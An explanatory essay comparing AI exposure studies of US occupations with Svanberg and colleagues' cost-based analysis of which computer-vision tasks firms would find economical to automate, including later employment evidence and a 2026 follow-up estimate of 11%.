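# Maja Svanberg's economic-viability argument and AI exposure studies of jobs

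## What do AI exposure studies measure?

AI exposure is a measure of how far artificial intelligence could affect a task or an occupation, regardless of what it would cost to use. Researchers have estimated it for nearly every occupation in the United States. Maja Svanberg argues that technical feasibility alone cannot show how AI will spread, because deploying a technology is ultimately an economic decision. Svanberg is a computer scientist and former data engineer who has worked at Spotify, Palantir and Einride, according to MIT FutureTech's profile *Maja Svanberg*. She first made the argument in her MIT master's thesis, *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (June 2023), supervised by Neil Thompson. In an interview with MIT's Technology and Policy Program, where she studied, she said she had asked whether computer vision (software that interprets images) is "a good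 financial investment", and not only whether anyone has a use for it. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (January 2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues found that the tasks firms would save money by automating account for only 23% of the pay for all tasks exposed to computer vision. They criticize nearly all earlier exposure studies for being vague about when automation will happen and how extensive it will be. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the earlier researchers measured and what they claimed their measures showed.

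### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Exposure studies of American jobs usually start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers 1,016 occupational titles and contains more than 19,000 task statements, which are linked to some 2,000 broader "detailed work activities". It also rates occupations on the abilities, skills and knowledge they require. Workers and occupational experts supply much of the data, and the staff keep revising it. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists updates to 218 occupations in August 2026.

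A database like this lets researchers divide a job into tasks and assess each one separately. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) gives the usual rule that workers are more exposed when AI can perform more of their occupation's tasks.

A job's exposure score can depend on whether a study scores activities or tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) give the example of the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions". O*NET attaches it both to gambling cage workers, who cash checks for patrons in person, and to online merchants, who confirm orders by e-mail. Scoring the activity gives both jobs the same mark, but scoring their tasks can distinguish them. Jobs may not divide neatly into tasks, however. Eloundou and colleagues warn that a list of tasks may leave out tacit skills, and that some tasks cannot start until others are complete.

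### Labelling whole occupations

One of the best-known estimates in this literature came from judgements about entire occupations. In *The Future of Employment* (2013; journal version 2017), Frey and Osborne asked how susceptible American jobs were to automation by computer-controlled equipment. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and read the O*NET description of each. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not.

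To reach the other 632, they needed something that O*NET records for every job. They chose nine ratings that matched what they saw as the remaining engineering bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to examples without fixing its shape in advance, to relate the nine ratings to the labels. The classifier gives each occupation a score *f*, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability:

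P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of zero means even odds, and a large positive score means near certainty.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different random splits. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but no evidence that they were right. Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy guesses about whether a job could be automated, which nobody could know until it had been.

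Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 0.7. Another 19% was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations below 0.3. They considered dishwashing, for example, more susceptible than public relations work because it requires little social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take. They left out future wages, the price of capital, labour shortages, regulation and political resistance. They did cite evidence that cotton production first mechanised in Britain because wages there were so high relative to the price of capital, a historical example of the economic point Svanberg later made. They still expected automation because labour is the scarce factor, so in the long run wages should rise relative to capital prices and make automation steadily more profitable.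 That may well be true, but it is little help in predicting how much automation will happen in any particular decade.

They were less careful about timing. They wrote that computers could take over the high-risk jobs within an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. Nothing in the method supports either claim. The probabilities estimate only whether equipment could do a job, and the 70 labels used to train the classifier contained no information about dates.

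### Linking AI to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, compared AI applications with the abilities each occupation uses, rather than judging whether a machine could do any given job. They built on a method they had published in 2018. O*NET describes each occupation as a weighted mix of 52 abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. The study used ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had tracked. Respondents to a crowd-sourced survey rated how closely each application relates to each ability.

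Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, *A*. The occupation's score is then an average over the 52 abilities, in which each ability counts according to its prevalence (*L*) and importance (*I*) in the job:

AI Occupational Exposure = Σ(*A* × *L* × *I*) / Σ(*L* × *I*)

An imaginary job that draws equally on two abilities, with exposures of 6 and 2, would score 4. That score is meaningful only in comparison with another job's score. It is not a share of tasks, a number of hours or a probability. The scores therefore produce a ranking, with genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries at the top, but no overall percentage to compare with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

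After the release of ChatGPT, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, recalculated the scores using only language modelling, giving the other nine applications a weight of zero. Telemarketers moved to first place, followed by many kinds of university teachers. But most occupations barely moved, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.979. This suggests that the score depends largely on how much a job draws on mental rather than physical abilities, and much less on which kind of AI has advanced.

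The score also doesn't show whether AI would assist telemarketers or replace them. A language model could listen to a customer and suggest replies to the human caller, or a bot could make the call alone. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to stay neutral between the two, and said the outcome would depend on the specifics of the occupation. They did not estimate what either system would cost or when firms would adopt it. Svanberg and her co-authors describe exposure measures as proxies that measure similarity between work and AI capabilities, which is accurate for this method.

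### Halving the time a task takes

Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, studied single tasks. They asked whether access to a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a worker of average expertise needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. They considered quality equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

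Raters put each task into one of these categories:

- E0, no exposure: the model does not halve the time, or it makes the result worse. Repairing defective products falls here, since it takes hands.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone halves the time, as in translating a text or summarising a medium-length document.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chatbot alone falls short, but a program built on top of it could halve the time. The rubric gives the example of an allergist who prescribes medication, where the model can suggest a diagnosis but a human has to make the final decision.

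A fourth label covered tasks that need image tools, and the researchers merged it into E2 for the analysis.

The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, also rated the tasks. On E1, the humans and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in that category, and two raters who picked 15% at random would agree about three quarters of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings on E1 was only 0.22, so they often disagreed about which tasks belonged in it. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators did not come from a wide range of occupations and may have misjudged unfamiliar work.

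Three measures add up the categories differently. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. The measure α counts only the E1 tasks and gives 20%. The measure β also counts each E2 task as half and gives 40%. The measure ζ counts E1 and E2 tasks in full and gives 60%.

| Measure | What it counts | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 15% | 14% |
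| β | E1 + half of E2 | 31% | 35% |
| ζ | E1 + E2 | 47% | 56% |

*GPTs are GPTs* reports that about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% have at least half. Both figures use β, so "half of their tasks" can mean different things. An occupation reaches a β of 50% if a chatbot alone speeds up half of its tasks, or if a chatbot alone speeds up none of them but added software could speed up every one. The result depends heavily on the measure. On the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% have half or more exposed once other tools count in full. In the *Science* version of the paper, the corresponding shares of jobs are 1.8% and just over 46%.

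Public relations specialists come near the top, with a β of 81% from the human raters, while dishwashers are among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks. This reverses Frey and Osborne's ordering. They also found low-wage jobs most at risk, whereas exposure to language models tends to rise with wages. The two studies considered different technologies. Frey and Osborne had robots and pattern recognition in mind, and a language model cannot do physical work such as washing dishes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) make a similar observation about three other indices, including an earlier one by Felten and colleagues, each of which rests on its own assumptions about what AI can do.

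### Where "about 50% of tasks" comes from

At the start of their paper, Svanberg and colleagues credit Eloundou and colleagues with finding that large language models could leave about half of all tasks "at least partially automated". That number is ζ, in the last row of the table, which Eloundou and colleagues present as an upper bound. It is 47% on the human ratings and 56% on GPT-4's. Without added software or image tools, the figures are 15% and 14%, so about two thirds of the human estimate and three quarters of GPT-4's depend on those tools.

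Some of that software existed in 2023. Eloundou and colleagues mention GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and Casetext's tools for legal research. Raters were told to choose E2 if it was "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time. They did not need to know of an existing product or consider what the software would cost to build. The line between E1 and E2 also reflects the model limits assumed at the time. The rubric assumed a model that could take in 2,000 words and had no information from the past year, so tasks involving longer documents or recent facts counted as needing added software.

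The phrase "partially automated" can also mislead, because a worker who finishes a report in half the time is still writing the report. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without separating help for workers from their replacement. Half of all tasks also doesn't mean half of all working hours or pay. The figure is an average over task statements, so a duty that takes up most of the week can count for no more than an occasional one. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the relative importance of tasks led to some curious results, such as a fairly high exposure for barbers.

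Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt language models or analyse adoption systematically. They expected it to depend on cost, regulation, the preferences of workers and firms, and how far people trust the output. The exposure researchers had therefore largely acknowledged the limit that Svanberg and her co-authors raise about timing and cost, though Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* reports early evidence that AI predictions correlate with changes in firms' hiring. The closest any of these methods comes to estimating cost is the half weight in β, which Eloundou and colleagues included because added software requires further investment. They applied the same weight to every E2 task, whether a whole profession could share the software or a single small firm would have to pay for it.

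## How does the cost test work, and what did it find?

Svanberg and colleagues put a price on each system instead of giving every task the same weight. For each task that computer vision could in principle do, they estimated what a firm would spend on a system and what it already spends on the workers who do the task. Call the first cost *M*, for machine, and the second *H*, for human labour. *T* is 1 if computer vision could do the task and 0 if it could not. The adoption rule is then:

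*E* = 1 if *T* = 1 and *M* < *H*; otherwise *E* = 0

A task with *E* = 1 is economically attractive. Both costs depend on the firm, so the same task can pass at a supermarket chain and fail at a corner shop. Adding up over all firms and all vision tasks gives the fraction of exposed compensation (the pay and benefits that workers receive for doing exposed tasks) that firms would save money by automating:

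*F* = Σ(*E* × *H*) / Σ*H*

If a firm paid $300,000 for inspecting parts and $100,000 for checking shelves, and only the inspection was worth automating, *F* for that firm would be 75%.

The rule leaves out benefits because, in the model, the AI system and the worker are equally accurate. The system's accuracy is set to match that of the least accurate worker an employer would keep. Svanberg and colleagues argue that a less accurate system could not replace anyone, and that a more accurate one would cost so much more that it would rarely become attractive first. The first claim is weaker, since a less accurate system can still save hours if a worker handles the hard cases. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, using a new model with different inputs, and estimated that about 11% of exposed compensation was attractive to automate.

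### Choosing the vision tasks

No earlier study offered a usable list of vision tasks, so Svanberg and colleagues made their own by hand. One existing set of scores for image-based work, for example, rated disposing of biomedical waste highly, though they saw no obvious use for computer vision in it. They treated each pairing of an O*NET task with one of its detailed work activities as a separate task. They picked 190 activities from the full list that suggested a use for computer vision, which left 1,922 pairings to read. They kept 420, of which 414 occur in US businesses outside farming, though Rai (2024), in *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs*, gives the number as about 1,000.

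Many of the choices were matters of judgement. Diagnosing fractures from X-rays involves analysing medical data and diagnosing conditions, but only the analysis counts as a vision task, because the team assumed that a clinician still makes the official diagnosis. Checking costumes under stage lights doesn't count, because the standard changes with every production. Driving and flying don't count either, because they need complicated systems besides vision, so the results leave out self-driving vehicles. Several team members reviewed the list, and they think few tasks were included by mistake but are less sure how many they missed.

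### Why accuracy drives the cost

The next input is how accurate a system has to be. Svanberg and colleagues asked people who knew each job for the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. They collected an average of nine answers per task through Prolific, an online survey platform. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the work, so they used the average required accuracy for the other tasks, 92%.

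To turn accuracy into money, they used a formula from Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*. It assumes that a firm starts with a foundation model, here one that has already learned from a large collection of general images, and fine-tunes it on labelled images of its own. For a task that consists of sorting images into categories, the formula is:

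log₁₀(error) = −0.81 − 0.12 × log₁₀(images) + 0.61 × complexity

Complexity runs from near 0 for a simple choice to 1 for telling apart a thousand kinds of object. Error falls as the number of images grows, but the exponent is only 0.12, so halving the error takes roughly 300 times as many images.

Take a system that only has to sort ingredients into fresh and spoiled, at 32 cents for each labelled image, the model's price when both the picture and the label are "cheap" to collect. Putting these values into the formula gives:

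| Required accuracy | Images needed | Cost of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 800 | $260 |
| 95% | 40,000 | $13,000 |
| 97.5% | 13 million | $4.1 million |

At 92% accuracy the data cost very little, but at 97.5% they cost more than a team of engineers. The model also assumes that the firm pays for a round of retraining each year, about as large as the first, because accuracy falls as conditions change. In her thesis, which presented an early version of the model, Svanberg identified data as the main driver of development costs and concluded that computer vision had an economic advantage only in the very largest enterprises.

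The formula is the least reliable part of the model. About 40% of the vision tasks need more than 95% accuracy, but the formula isn't based on any data from that range. Thompson and colleagues fitted it to 48 published results and eight IBM client projects, then tested it on six more cases. In one of those, it predicted a 1% error, but the real system had 45%.

A more accurate prediction, for a system at the medical device maker Boston Scientific, may be more worrying. The formula predicted a 4% error from 61,000 images, and the system achieved 1%. That is a decent forecast of error, but the cost model uses the formula in reverse, to calculate how many images a required error rate would take. By that calculation, reaching 1% would take about five billion images. If other firms perform as well as Boston Scientific, the model greatly overstates what high accuracy costs. Svanberg and colleagues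 tried two other published scaling laws (rules relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it) and saw no substantial change in their results, though they concede that extrapolation can have larger effects.

Complexity is also a rough estimate. The researchers couldn't get reliable answers about it from workers in several pilot surveys, so they read each task description and judged the lowest and highest number of categories a system might have to recognise. Image prices come from survey answers on a scale from "very cheap" to "very expensive", which the researchers converted into dollars with their own formula. The most expensive labelled image costs $31.25.

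### The rest of the bill

Besides data, a firm pays engineers to build and maintain the system and pays for computing time to train, retrain and run it. The model adds these up over an assumed life of five years:

*M* = building + data + training + Σ [(maintenance + new data) / 1.05ᵗ + (running + retraining) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

The sum covers five years, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 4. Dividing by 1.05 for each year applies a 5% discount rate, so a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today. The 1.22 reflects an assumption that computing gets cheaper every year.

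Computing costs hardly affect the result. The cost model assumes that an hour on a graphics processor, the chip that does the calculations, costs $0.34, or $0.40 after allowing for idle time. By its formula, even training on the 13 million images in the table would cost less than $20. That is probably too low, since image models use many of their parameters several times per image, but even a thousand times that amount would be small. The calculation assumes VGG-19, an image model designed in 2014. Its age affects the cost of data more than the cost of computing, because a newer foundation model may be more accurate at the start and need less fine-tuning, a possibility Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge.

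Engineering costs much more, and the estimate comes from a single project, a demand-forecasting system that didn't involve computer vision. Building it took six months and cost $1,765,000, and maintaining it cost $242,840 a year. About four fifths of the building cost went to six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, while the client's own engineers cost less than half as much. The model applies these figures to every task, whether the system has to spot spoiled flour or read an ultrasound scan.

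On the other side of the comparison is the cost of labour:

*H* = Σ (wage × 1.449 × share of the job × number of workers) / 1.05ᵗ

Multiplying by 1.449 adds benefits to wages. Each task's share of the job comes from O*NET's ratings of how important the tasks are. In a made-up job with two tasks, kneading dough (importance 5) and mixing it (importance 3), kneading would account for five eighths of the pay. These shares don't measure time, although Stackpole describes them that way in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*

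The number of workers is also partly a guess. No public data show how many people in each occupation work at each firm, so the model divides the staff of a single-site firm equally among ten occupations. This understates the number of bakers in a bakery, and makes automation look less attractive in any firm where most people do the same work.

### A bakery with five bakers

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?*, illustrate the test with a small bakery that is considering a camera system to check its ingredients. The bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, and checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work. The possible saving is 5 × $48,000 × 6%, or $14,400 a year, which they conclude is far less than a system would cost.

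They don't calculate how much less, but the model's inputs are enough to do so. At a 5% discount rate, $14,400 a year for five years is worth about $65,500 today. The paper gives two sets of engineering costs to compare with that, the standard set above and one for a "bare-bones" system. The bare-bones set includes only two part-time engineers and occasional expert advice, and it assumes that data and computing are free.

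| | Standard system | Bare-bones system |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Engineering over five years, in today's money | $2.87 million | $723,000 |
| Bakers needed to cover it | about 220 | about 56 |

The bakery would recover about 2% of the engineering cost of the standard system and 9% of the cost of the bare-bones one. These figures leave out employee benefits, as the original example does. Svanberg and colleagues call the $48,000 a salary, while Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, calls it compensation. If it is a salary, adding benefits lowers the break-even point to about 152 bakers for the standard system and 39 for the bare-bones one. Including the cost of data would raise the standard system's break-even point again.

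A system's minimum viable scale is the scale at which its average cost falls to that of human labour. Scale matters because almost all the cost is fixed. A firm with a thousand bakers pays for the engineering once, just as the firm with five does. Under the model's assumptions, running the system costs at most $48 a year for each baker whose checking it replaces, compared with $2,880 in pay for that checking.

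### What passes the test

Of all jobs in US businesses outside farming, 36% include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that is economically attractive for the firm to automate. Most of these jobs consist largely of other work, so the share of compensation is more informative. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all compensation, and the ones that are attractive to automate account for 0.4%. Calculated before rounding, the attractive tasks make up 23% of compensation for vision tasks, which is the paper's well-known figure. Retail, health care, and transport and warehousing have the most vision work and also the most that is economically attractive to automate.

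Firm size explains much of the result. The median employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost none of the vision tasks pass the cost test. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision labour. Brookings says that even a firm with more than a million workers would lack the scale to automate the last 15%.

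Svanberg and colleagues also checked their measures against unemployment risk from 2010 to 2020. Exposure to computer vision and closeness to break-even together explain 10.9% of the variation in risk across occupations, months and states. The best earlier measure in their comparison explains 10.7%. This only weakly supports the cost test, because one of the two measures is plain exposure and they do not report how much closeness to break-even adds.

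### How far the 23% can move

Because the inputs are uncertain, the sensitivity tests matter more than the headline figure. Svanberg and colleagues changed one cost assumption at a time. They cut engineering costs to a fifth, halved the price of data, lowered the required accuracy, doubled the system's life to ten years and dropped retraining. The accuracy, data and engineering changes had the largest effects, but no single change raised the share above 33%. If a system were worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, for instance because a factory could run it for an extra shift, the share would be 30%.

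Firms pay vastly different amounts for different tasks. Some tasks would not justify a system costing $1,000, while others would justify one costing more than $100 million. Each halving of the cost therefore makes only a modest amount of additional work worth automating. Getting an input wrong by a factor of two changes the estimate little, though an error like the one for Boston Scientific is far larger.

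The bare-bones case better shows how much such errors could matter, because it assumes data is free. The share then rises to 49%, or 0.79% of all compensation. So even if the model badly overestimates the price of accuracy, about half of exposed compensation stays with workers, as long as each firm needs its own small engineering team. On that condition, the finding that most vision work is unattractive to automate is fairly secure, though the exact figure of 23% is less so, and a share in the thirties or forties is quite plausible.

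If one system did each task for the whole US economy, the share of exposed compensation that is attractive to automate would rise to 88%, even at the standard costs. Firms could share systems through AI-as-a-service, in which one provider sells a system to many firms and spreads the fixed cost among them. Sharing a system within a single industry would be enough for most of the gain. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that providers will reach that scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans, firms may refuse to share the images that a provider needs, and selling to thousands of separate businesses is slow and expensive. They simulated shared systems whose reach grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 20% a year, significant automation follows within a decade, while at 5% the full effect takes decades. The paper offers no evidence about which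 growth rate is likely.

### When cheaper systems would change the result

The projections for falling costs start in 2022 and assume that each firm still builds its own systems. If costs fall by 50% a year, half of exposed compensation becomes attractive to automate by 2026, though human labour is still cheaper for some tasks in 2042. If costs fall by 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042. For a 20% annual fall, Svanberg and colleagues say only that it would take decades for vision tasks to become economically efficient for firms. In their 50% scenario, costs fall by a factor of up to 16 before the share reaches half, and a fall of that size would take about twelve years at 20% a year. That would put the halfway point in the first half of the 2030s, with smaller firms and cheaper tasks following much later.

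Svanberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which the price of computing falls 22% a year, but computing is the smallest part of the cost. Engineers and labelled images cost more. The researchers expect both of these costs to fall through better developer tools, more digital records and better foundation models, but they have no measured rate for either. They note that the slowest-falling cost will limit how fast the total falls.

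Svanberg and colleagues also turned the projections into rates of job loss. If costs fall by 50% a year and firms automate each task in the year it becomes attractive, workers would lose 6–8% of vision-task compensation a year at the peak. For comparison, US private employers eliminated about 11% of jobs a year between 2017 and 2019, while creating slightly more. The peak rate excludes the 23% that was already attractive to automate at the start. They expect that share to be automated first, causing a significant shock to the labour market.

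## Do exposure studies overstate near-term automation?

Svanberg and colleagues criticize exposure studies for giving no timeline, ignoring what AI systems cost, and mixing tasks that AI could take over with tasks where it would only help. These criticisms are mostly accurate, but they don't show that the studies overstate near-term automation. An exposure score with no date attached isn't a near-term forecast, so it can't be too high as one. Readers who treat it as a forecast can still greatly overestimate automation. If they assumed firms would automate every vision task, they would expect about four times as much automation as the cost test supports, though only slightly too much if firms shared systems across the whole economy.

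### How fair are the charges?

Eloundou and colleagues and Felten and colleagues gave no dates for automation, and Frey and Osborne's guess of a decade or two had no basis in their method. The one exception Svanberg and colleagues know of is a 2023 McKinsey report that put AI adoption at anywhere from 4% to 55%. They object that such a wide range is hard to draw conclusions from. Their own projections are about as wide, because they had to assume how fast costs would fall. Half of exposed compensation becomes attractive to automate by 2026 in their fastest scenario, but only after 2042 in their slowest.

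Svanberg and colleagues are also right that the best-known studies didn't estimate what an AI system would cost. But their claim that exposure studies don't directly consider technical feasibility either is too harsh. Frey and Osborne judged feasibility, and so did Eloundou and colleagues, although neither study measured how accurate the work had to be. The criticism fits Felten and colleagues better, because they scored abilities rather than tasks.

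The criticism that exposure studies mix full and partial automation applies to Eloundou and colleagues, but not to Frey and Osborne, who counted only jobs that equipment could do completely. Svanberg and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out partial automation, which they acknowledge gives an incomplete view of adoption. They cite a survey in which 83% of executives expected AI to assist workers rather than automate their work. They also cite a study of AI start-ups, in which 98% built products to enhance what customers could do and only half helped customers cut labour costs. If most adoption is of this kind, their 23% estimate is little help in predicting how much firms will use AI, even if it is right about replacement.

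### A separate list of exposed tasks

Svanberg and colleagues could not simply add costs to an existing exposure score. The abilities that Felten and colleagues scored don't correspond to single tasks that a machine could take over, and Eloundou and colleagues covered only language tasks. Webb (2019) compared patents with job tasks, but his data don't easily separate computer vision from other kinds of AI. A 2018 dataset by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock marked image-based tasks but included too many with no obvious use for computer vision.

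The 23% therefore applies only to the researchers' own list of tasks and can't be used to correct published exposure scores. For example, multiplying Eloundou and colleagues' 47% by 0.23 would not give a realistic estimate for language models, because the 47% is a share of tasks rather than pay and covers different work.

### Predicting unemployment

The unemployment data do allow a direct comparison with earlier measures. Svanberg and colleagues repeated a 2023 analysis by Frank and colleagues, who had used state unemployment office records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to receive benefits. The analysis compares how much of the variation in that risk each measure explains across broad occupational groups, states and months from 2010 to 2020. The earlier measures include one by Arntz and colleagues (2016), who estimated automation risk in rich countries from the tasks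 in each job.

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Svanberg and colleagues: vision exposure and closeness to break-even | 10.9% |
| Arntz and colleagues: automation risk | 10.7% |
| Webb: exposure to AI, robots and software | 8.9% |
| Felten and colleagues: AI exposure (2018 version) | 1.2% |
| Frey and Osborne: probability of computerisation | 0.1% |

Svanberg and colleagues explain only 0.2 percentage points more of the variation than Arntz and colleagues, which is too small a lead to choose between the top two. Svanberg and colleagues used two variables, while Arntz and colleagues used one and no information about costs. Both leave about 89% of the variation unexplained.

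The low scores at the bottom also count less against the exposure measures than they seem to. In the version by Felten and colleagues, occupations with more AI exposure had lower unemployment risk. This doesn't contradict the measure, which was never meant to distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. The data also end in 2020, before the first decade of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" was over.

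The test also can't isolate the effect of cost. Closeness to break-even has a statistically significant link with unemployment risk even after accounting for vision exposure, which is the best support for the cost test in these data. But Svanberg and colleagues calculated closeness partly from wages and the number of workers, so it may just reflect which occupations are large or badly paid. The analysis uses only about two dozen occupational groups, which leaves few independent comparisons. Few firms used AI in those years (Svanberg and colleagues cite a study that found AI-related technologies in fewer than 6% of firms), so the cost of computer vision probably explains little of who lost a job.

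### Young workers in exposed jobs

More recent data give better evidence for exposure scores. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked employment using records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release. Because exposed workers might work for struggling firms, they controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm.

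Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The result also held without technology firms. The losses came mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. This supports Svanberg and colleagues' objection to combining automation and assistance, because a single exposure score would hide the difference.

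In an August 2026 revision with data to June, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19%. The earlier 16% included the controls for firms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. On the newer measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article by 冷眸 (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The 19% compares these young workers' employment with what it would have been had it kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. It doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. For example, the gap could be 19% if exposed employment fell by 11% while less exposed employment grew by 10%. 冷眸 attributes the gap mostly to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

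Critics have suggested that rising interest rates explain the decline. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Other problems are harder to dismiss, and 冷眸 reports that the researchers acknowledge several of them in the revision. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widespread. It is larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. The estimates also depend more on the choice of model once the researchers account for each firm's overall hiring.

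Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable effect in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed did not change this result.

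Both findings could be correct. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a shop job reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Exposure scores may therefore have identified where hiring would weaken first, though they did not indicate how large the effect would be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find no widespread job displacement across the economy.

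### How many businesses use AI?

Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* gives a Census figure of about 30% for businesses with more than 250 employees. It also cites a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms in which 88% had used AI in at least one business function. Estimates of adoption therefore depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and what counts as use.

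These figures are a reason not to treat exposure as adoption, but they can't measure how much exposure scores overstate automation. They count businesses, while exposure studies count tasks or rank occupations, and a business can use AI without completely automating any task. Higher use among large firms fits the cost test, but it would also fit other explanations, such as large firms having more departments where someone might try AI.

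### Why did the vision estimate fall to 11%?

Li and colleagues, a team that includes four of the original study's five authors, returned to computer vision with a model in which firms can automate part of a task. A hospital might buy a system that separates normal scans from abnormal ones and leave the detailed diagnosis to a radiologist. In the model, the firm chooses the level of accuracy that minimizes its total cost, including the wages of the workers who finish the task.

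To estimate how much work a system saves, they use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the right answer is. Let *H*₀ be the uncertainty before anyone looks at an image, *H*ₐ what remains after the AI system has looked, and *H*ᵣ what remains when the work meets the required standard. If the system falls short of the standard, the share of the visual work it saves is:

*r* = (*H*₀ − *H*ₐ) / (*H*₀ − *H*ᵣ)

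Suppose a biologist has to decide which of 500 equally likely species an animal belongs to. The uncertainty starts at about 6.2, the natural logarithm of 500. If an AI system reduces it to 1.7 and the required standard is 0.2, the system provides 4.5 of the 6.0 reduction needed, which the formula counts as saving 75% of the work. Li and colleagues base the formula on psychological experiments in which people took longer to respond when the outcome was more uncertain. The formula leaves out the extra time needed to check the system's suggestions, so it may overestimate the savings.

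They find that firms would save money by automating 10.8% of exposed compensation, of which 8.4 points come from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. It seems odd that this is less than half the earlier 23%, since the option of partial automation can't make a task less attractive to automate. But Li and colleagues also changed what they count and what they assume:

- **Labour savings:** Once a task passed the original test, all the pay for it counted. The new model counts only the labour that AI saves. It also leaves out the non-visual part of each task, such as listening to a truck's engine during an inspection, so there are fewer savings to cover the fixed cost.
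- **Required accuracy:** The original study used the worst error rate a qualified worker could have. The new one uses workers' typical error rate, which is lower, so full automation needs a better system.
- **Number of systems:** Inspecting a light truck involves about 20 separate visual checks, and the new model requires a system for each. If the whole inspection may have a 5% error rate, each check may have only 0.25%.
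- **Upkeep:** Firms collect new data and retrain six times a year rather than once.
- **Engineering:** Adjusting for wage growth raises the cost of building a system from $1.77 million to $2.14 million.

Assumptions about computing may also affect the estimate. The new model includes a thousand rounds of training during development. Its table also lists the graphics processor's speed as four trillion operations per hour, citing Svanberg and colleagues, but they used four trillion per *second*. If the model's calculations also used the hourly figure, they may greatly overstate the cost of training, and the 11% estimate would be too low.

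Li and colleagues don't calculate how much each change contributes to the lower figure. It therefore doesn't mean that computer vision became less attractive between 2024 and 2026, and it is no more reliable than the original. In both models, few firms could justify building their own systems, but more could if they shared them. In the new model, the attractive share rises from 11% to 97% if all the firms in an industry group use the same system.

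Exposure alone would also hide large differences between occupations. With systems shared at that level, AI could save 24% of airport security screeners' work, which is almost all of their visual tasks. It could save only 6% of zoologists' work, less than half of their visual tasks, because distinguishing more than 250 kinds of animal takes a much more expensive system.

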